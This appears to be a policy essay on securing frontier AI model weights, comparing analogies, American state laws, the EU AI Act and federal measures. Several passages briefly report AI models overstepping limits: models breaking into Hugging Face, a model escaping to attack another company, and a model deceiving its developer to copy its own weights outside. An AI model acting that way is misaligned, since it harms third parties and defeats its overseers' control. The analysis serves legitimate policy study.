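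Securing model weights is similar to securing dangerous pathogens. Bacteria can multiply, much as weights can be copied, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, which the laboratory may not miss. American laboratories that keep anthrax and similar agents must register with the government, let the FBI check everyone who has access, and report any theft or loss. Such rules may not stop an insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who had permission to work with anthrax.

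The nuclear comparison fails because weights can be copied. International inspectors treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and weighing the remaining stock can reveal that this much is missing. Police who find the stolen metal can take it back. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so inspectors would have to monitor the ways data can leave instead of counting the stock.

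Daily commercial use is less of an obstacle, because private companies run nuclear reactors every day and sell the electricity. But customers who buy electricity get no uranium, whereas outsiders can use a released model's answers to train their own models to copy some of its abilities, however well the developer guards the weights.

Nuclear regulation also requires less of companies than Arnold's comparison suggests. US rules describe the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to stop, but they expressly exempt private operators from designing their plants to withstand attack by a foreign enemy. Defending against an enemy state is mainly the government's job. A similar division of responsibility for AI would require developers to stop criminals and most insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, and would use public money and government agencies to reach any higher level.

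Classified information is the closest match to model weights. Spies copy it without removing the original, and thousands of private contractors handle it under government rules. Companies have worked under this strict security for decades, but vetting has limits. Schulte and Williams both had lawful access through their jobs to the hacking tools they took.

### Objections to a mandate

Some experts who think current security is inadequate still don't call for laws requiring companies to improve it. Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, but they recommend technical standards, a small pilot project and voluntary help from the National Security Agency. There is a good argument for taking these steps before legislating on SL5, because a law can't sensibly require technology that nobody has finished. That is a poor reason to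 delay requiring background checks and limits on who can copy model weights.

A company can also follow every rule and still have bad security. Auditors certified the American retailer Target under the payment card industry's standard in September 2013, weeks before hackers began stealing data on about 40 million cards. A regulator can reduce this problem by testing whether security works instead of reading paperwork. US officials stage mock assaults on nuclear plants at least every three years, and the strictest option from Mitch and colleagues includes attempted break-ins by the government. Such tests would not prove that a developer could stop the best foreign intelligence service, but they would expose a developer whose security was weaker than its documents described.

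Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in expertise between frontier developers and everyone else, including regulators, courts and academics. This gap is a strong argument against a statute that lists particular products or settings, because the list would soon be out of date. It does not make lawsuits a better option, because jurors would have to judge the same precautions with even less expertise and with a disaster fresh in their minds. Ramakrishnan spends most of the article defending negligence law against other kinds of liability, but ends by calling for regulation in advance.

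The fixed costs of security favour large companies. A security team that costs $50 million a year equals 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a legal threshold set at today's frontier will later cover much smaller firms, because ordinary models keep improving. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, but that could miss a contractor that only hosts someone else's weights.

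A legislature could instead apply the security duty only to models that show dangerous capabilities in testing, and end it for a model once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Most small firms would then never be subject to the duty. A small firm that did hold a hazardous model would have a weak claim to an exemption, since lawsuits barely deter a company that cannot pay damages. To comply, it could rent space in a secure data centre or store the weights with a company that has one.

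Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), is more worried about secrecy and power. Information about dangerous models is moving into intelligence agencies, where outsiders cannot check it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, were assigned to evaluate what had gone wrong. Leicht expects many people would have trusted an intelligence agency much less. Arnold's plan to make the most dangerous models state secrets would increase that risk. But lawmakers can require weights to be kept secret and still allow test results to be published. Outside researchers could test a model through a controlled connection and publish what they found, though those who need to read the weights directly would still face the restrictions described earlier.

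Government access could create new openings for thieves. A regulator's files would describe every developer's weaknesses, and hackers could steal them. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Copies of weights would be more valuable to thieves. Ramakrishnan cites a news report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases. If each site that holds a copy independently has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak across five sites is 4.9%. A statute should therefore require inspectors to work at the developer's site and forbid them to take copies away.

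Leicht expects officials with early access to models to start delaying releases they dislike. A law that covered only the storage of weights would give them less opportunity to do this than one that also covered releases, but they could still invent security problems as a pretext for delay.

The last objection is that open-weight models will soon match the models the law protects. This limits how much security is worth requiring. In the earlier example, where a leaked model did $260 million of extra harm before open models caught up, reducing the chance of a leak by four percentage points is worth only about $10 million. A legislature that required a $300 million control for such a model would waste most of the money. In the biological example, where the expected harm is $65 billion, the same reduction is worth $2.6 billion. The objection therefore defeats a mandate for most models, but not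 for those with expected harm that large.

### Ball's private alternative

Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and proposes a voluntary bargain. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies could try different rules and compete for developers.

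A thief is not a customer, so as Ball describes the bargain, victims of a leak could apparently still sue. Suppose that a legislature extended the protection to leaks. Developers would know in advance what satisfied the law, instead of waiting for a jury to tell them. Take the developer that expects to pay in one case out of ten, and suppose it fears that juries would blame it for a leak even if it had bought the $300 million control. Its expected payments to victims are:

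- without the control: 5% × 10% × $50 billion = $250 million
- with the control: 1% × 10% × $50 billion = $50 million
- with the control and certification: zero

Without certification, the control would save the developer $280 million, including $80 million of its own losses, which isn't enough for the developer to buy it. Certification raises the saving to $330 million, so the developer buys the control. Victims give up claims worth $50 million on average, but the chance of a leak falls from 5% to 1%. On these figures, Ball's bargain works better than liability alone.

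The promise of protection from lawsuits motivates only developers that fear them. A host with $500 million in assets expects to pay victims at most $2.5 million and would not spend $300 million to avoid that. The promise would also mean little to a developer whose main danger is secret theft by a state. Private certifiers also depend on the companies that choose them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but their success would depend heavily on whether the government was willing to shut down a lenient certifier.

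A legislature could keep the competing certifiers but make certification compulsory for anyone who holds a hazardous model. It would then not need to offer developers immunity to get them to participate, and victims could keep their claims.

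## What current and proposed laws require of developers

Lawmakers can require developers to have a security policy, which leaves each developer to decide how much protection to promise, or they can require a particular level of security. California, New York and Illinois require a policy, while the European Union requires security that is "adequate". By December 2026, Congress had not enacted either kind of requirement.

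### Security policies in three American states

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

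A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that it relies on passwords and confidentiality agreements, and then doing so.

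The duty still has some force, because the developer must follow its own framework. Google DeepMind, for example, has promised "Security Level 2+" against misuse of its more dangerous models. If its framework under the California law repeats that promise, breaking it is illegal. But Google could lower the promise at any time if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could also limit its exposure by promising very little.

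SB 53 does not make entirely clear which weights count as "unreleased". The clause most naturally covers the weights of a hosted model such as Claude, since nobody has released them. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish each model's "release date", which for a hosted model must mean the day customers could start using it. If a court read "unreleased" the same way, a developer could stop describing how it protects the weights once the model went on sale, even though the weights would be just as useful to a thief.

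Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer that promised the security control from the earlier examples and then left it out would save $300 million and risk a penalty of up to $1 million, unless a court treated the omission as many separate violations.

Employees may be a better check on developers than the penalty is. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. A security engineer who knows that the company skipped a promised control can therefore report it with legal protection.

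Some companies with dangerous weights escape most or all of these duties. The law does not apply to a company that only hosts someone else's model, because it has not trained one. A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model must report serious incidents, but it does not need a security policy, and the penalties apply only to large developers. A small model that helps design viruses would fall below the computing threshold. The legislature recognised part of this gap when it found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. As the earlier calculations showed, small companies also have the weakest financial reasons to protect a hazardous model.

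The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions and the same clause on unreleased weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core regulatory template. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

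New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office, funded by the large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could probably ask for more detail about how developers protect weights, but it is doubtful that it could demand better protection, since its powers are for implementing a disclosure law.

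From January 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must judge whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. But the Act does not require the auditor to attempt a break-in or assess which attackers the security would stop, so a developer could get a clean report by following a framework that promises little.

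From 1 January 2027, the Illinois Act requires large developers to file a statement of who they are and who owns them. The duty to publish and follow a framework, the only part of the Act that deals with protecting weights, starts a year later. Nee overstates the Act in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, writing that Illinois requires safeguards against the theft of weights from 1 January 2027.

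### Stronger duties that lawmakers dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to secure the most expensive models with "reasonable" protection and to take account of "advanced persistent threats". The security industry uses that term for patient, well-funded attackers, many of them states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the much milder SB 53 a year later.

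An early draft of New York's law was also stronger than the final version. That State Senate draft required a protocol with reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, praised the passed bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity, which would give the public some recourse against companies that failed to provide it.

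Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo that presents the changes as "clarifications", including published frameworks with standardised criteria. The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, replaced the original text with California's wording. Willkie (2025) reports that the original maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Both fell by 90%.

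"Reasonable" would have set a higher standard in the early draft of New York's law than it does in trade-secret law. In a trade-secret case, a court compares the owner's precautions with the secret's value to the owner. Under the draft, the protections would have had to reduce the risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model with few customers but a great capacity for harm would therefore have needed strong security.

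*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, defends the states' present approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This argument is less convincing against a duty of reasonable protection, because what counts as reasonable can change as attackers and the available defences change, without new legislation.

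### When a developer has to report a theft

In all three states, the copying of a frontier model's weights by an unauthorised person is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". These laws therefore don't require a developer to report a theft that it discovers before the thief has used the model.

They also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a hazardous model is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so the rule does not seem to apply when a warning would help most.

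Large losses without injuries are reportable only in narrow circumstances. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is reportable if it exceeds $1 billion in property damage, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group stole a model and directed its attacks, they could cause billions of dollars in damage without triggering a report.

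By contrast, the original New York bill would have required developers to report some incidents even if nobody was injured. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the theft, accidental release or escape of weights among them, as long as the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

To compare the deadlines, suppose that criminals copy a hazardous model on 1 March 2027 and that the developer discovers this on 3 March. On 1 June the criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. If the developer learns of the death and its cause on the same day, it has to report the theft by:

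- 6 March under New York's original bill
- 8 March under the EU's Code of Practice
- 4 June under the laws of New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours
- 16 June under California's law, which allows 15 days

Under the state laws, the developer's duty to report would begin only on 1 June, 90 days after it discovered the theft. If the hospital spent $30 million on repairs but no patient was harmed, none of the three state laws would require a report. A publicly traded developer might still have to announce the theft, because federal securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. Those rules protect investors, and an unlisted company has no such duty.

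The states may have wanted to avoid receiving many reports about mistaken logins. Requiring developers to report only the copying of a complete model would have achieved that, and the requirement would rarely apply.

Two incidents from 2026 show gaps in the present rules. Intruders at Fireworks AI reached customers' unfinished weights, but the company has presumably never trained a model above the threshold, so it was probably not a frontier developer, and nobody reported an injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, either. California does require a report, even without an injury, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that the exception applied because the models were undergoing a security test, although a test of hacking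 ability is not necessarily a test of deception.

Under the rule on deception, a developer may have to report within 15 days if its model deceives it in order to copy the model's own weights to an outside server. Oddly, if a person steals the same weights, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone is injured.

### Adequate security in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer with inadequate security breaks this law even if it has described that security honestly.

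The Act does not define "adequate", but under its preamble the protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*). Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted. Developers can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to secure their models. Most of the large American developers signed that chapter, but Meta declined to in 2025.

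A developer that signs the Code must set a security goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to include outsiders who are not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four measures against insiders:

- background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights or the systems that manage them
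- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks for tampering in the training data

Developers must also have independent outsiders review their security regularly. All this comes to roughly SL3, though the Code does not use RAND's levels.

The Code treats any copying of model weights, including theft and copying by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right. The deadline for reporting such a breach to the EU's AI Office is five days, according to the law firm BCLP.

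The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is close to the limit suggested earlier for a security duty. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, although the Code's other rules require the developer to assess the risks of publishing them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order a recall, which in the AI Act means taking a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. A 20% chance of that fine would justify buying the $300 million control, even if the developer ignores every other loss from a leak. The same company would pay at most $3 million for first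 violations of all three American state laws, or 1% of the price of the control.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

The American laws cover models that only the developer's own staff use, which matters because a thief gains the most time by stealing a model before its release. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never sells access. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are about the danger of using the model, so they may leave out theft. The published framework should deal with theft, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's "storage".

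European law is weaker for unreleased models. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach it. The Code partly makes up for this, because signatories agree to protect a model over its whole life, including the months before release. But the Act might never cover a model that a company built only to speed up its own AI research, the kind for which Google DeepMind sets its highest security level.

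The table compares the four laws. The EU entry combines the Act with the Code, which binds only those who sign it.

| Law | Whom it binds | Security required | Who checks | Report after a theft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a policy and follow it | Attorney General, helped by protected whistleblowers | 15 days, if someone is injured | $1 million per violation |
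| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Publish a detailed policy and follow it | New state office and Attorney General | 72 hours, if someone is injured | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (policy and audit from January 2028) | As in California | Publish a policy and follow it | Yearly independent auditor and Attorney General | 72 hours, if someone is injured | $1 million, then $3 million |
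| EU, AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | "Adequate" protection, including against criminals and insiders | AI Office and independent reviewers | 5 days, injury not needed | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What is known about compliance

Very little public evidence shows whether developers obey these laws. Of the state laws, only California's was in force during 2026, and the state need not publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The summaries will be anonymous and combine many reports. A summary that listed no thefts would be weak evidence that weights were safe, because developers need not report a theft that injured nobody.

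*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence for later laws. Developers design and disclose their own safeguards, and the government then checks the disclosures. The report concludes that California still needs to build its capacity for assessment and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. The rules on stolen weights show both problems, since the state will learn of a theft late or never and no outsider has to test the defences. One author has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the system well, but not all of them are disinterested.

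Compliance is even harder to judge because developers may redact details from their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity. California requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years but doesn't require an auditor to read it. The best public evidence is still from Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies' written policies before any of the three state laws took effect.

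### The export-control order of June 2026

Federal officials have sometimes regulated weights directly. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, before he took office, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Neither measure set a standard for how well developers had to protect weights inside the United States.

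On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to require licences for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, including for Americans, until 1 July. Export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, and a company cannot quickly check the nationality of every customer. Turning the models off for everyone was presumably the safest way to comply.

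The order shows how much control a government has over a hosted model. Officials gave it to one company with a known address, and for almost three weeks none of that company's customers could use the models. Officials did not have to find any users or seize any files.

If someone had instead put the weights of Mythos on a public torrent on 1 June, the department could still have given Anthropic the same order and forbidden any American it identified from sending a copy abroad. But a downloader in another country, running the model on a rented server, would have had no reason to stop. The order would have taken Mythos away from defenders like Mozilla but not from attackers who had the leaked copy.

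When a model leaks, the public loses a safeguard that does not appear in the developer's accounts. While the developer has the only copies, a government that discovers a danger late can still have the model turned off, but after a leak it can only make lawful use harder.

The federal government has also sought more influence over releases. A separate executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the two measures together amount to licensing in practice. Even a formal licensing system would do little to prevent theft if it covered only releases, because weights can be stolen before then. It would help only if officials made good security a condition of approval and checked it while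 the developer was still training the model.

### Bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They would affect the protection of weights mostly indirectly:

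- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not require any particular level of security.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The regulator might look at security at that point, but the weights would already have existed for some time.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could notice poor security during training, which no inspector does today.

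The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms other people. That could cover a model that escapes and attacks another company, as OpenAI's models did. It would less clearly cover attacks with stolen weights, because the model would be doing what the thief intends. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, or around July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

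The American AI Security Act, proposed in September 2026, and a draft bill that Anthropic wrote itself had not become law either.

### Protection against states

No law in force requires security that would stop a capable foreign intelligence service. The American state laws set no level of security. The EU's Code sets a minimum that covers criminals and insiders, and it requires a developer to plan for a state attacker only if the developer expects one. American officials discuss the threat so openly that a frontier developer would struggle to claim it expects none. Even so, the Code would require that developer only to plan for a state attacker, not to be able to stop one.

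The word "adequate" in Article 55 could support a stricter rule. The Commission could decide that for the most hazardous models only protection against states is adequate, and a developer that disagreed could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission would then have to determine what, if anything, would stop a state, and RAND's experts disagree about that. SB 1047 and New York's early draft mentioned sophisticated attackers but required only reasonable protection. A court might have found that a developer met that standard if it did its best and still lost its weights to a foreign government.

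A developer at SL3 could probably comply with every one of these statutes and still have its most dangerous model copied by an intelligence service. Even if the developer discovered the theft, it would have no duty to report it to any of the three American states as long as the service kept quiet and nobody was injured.
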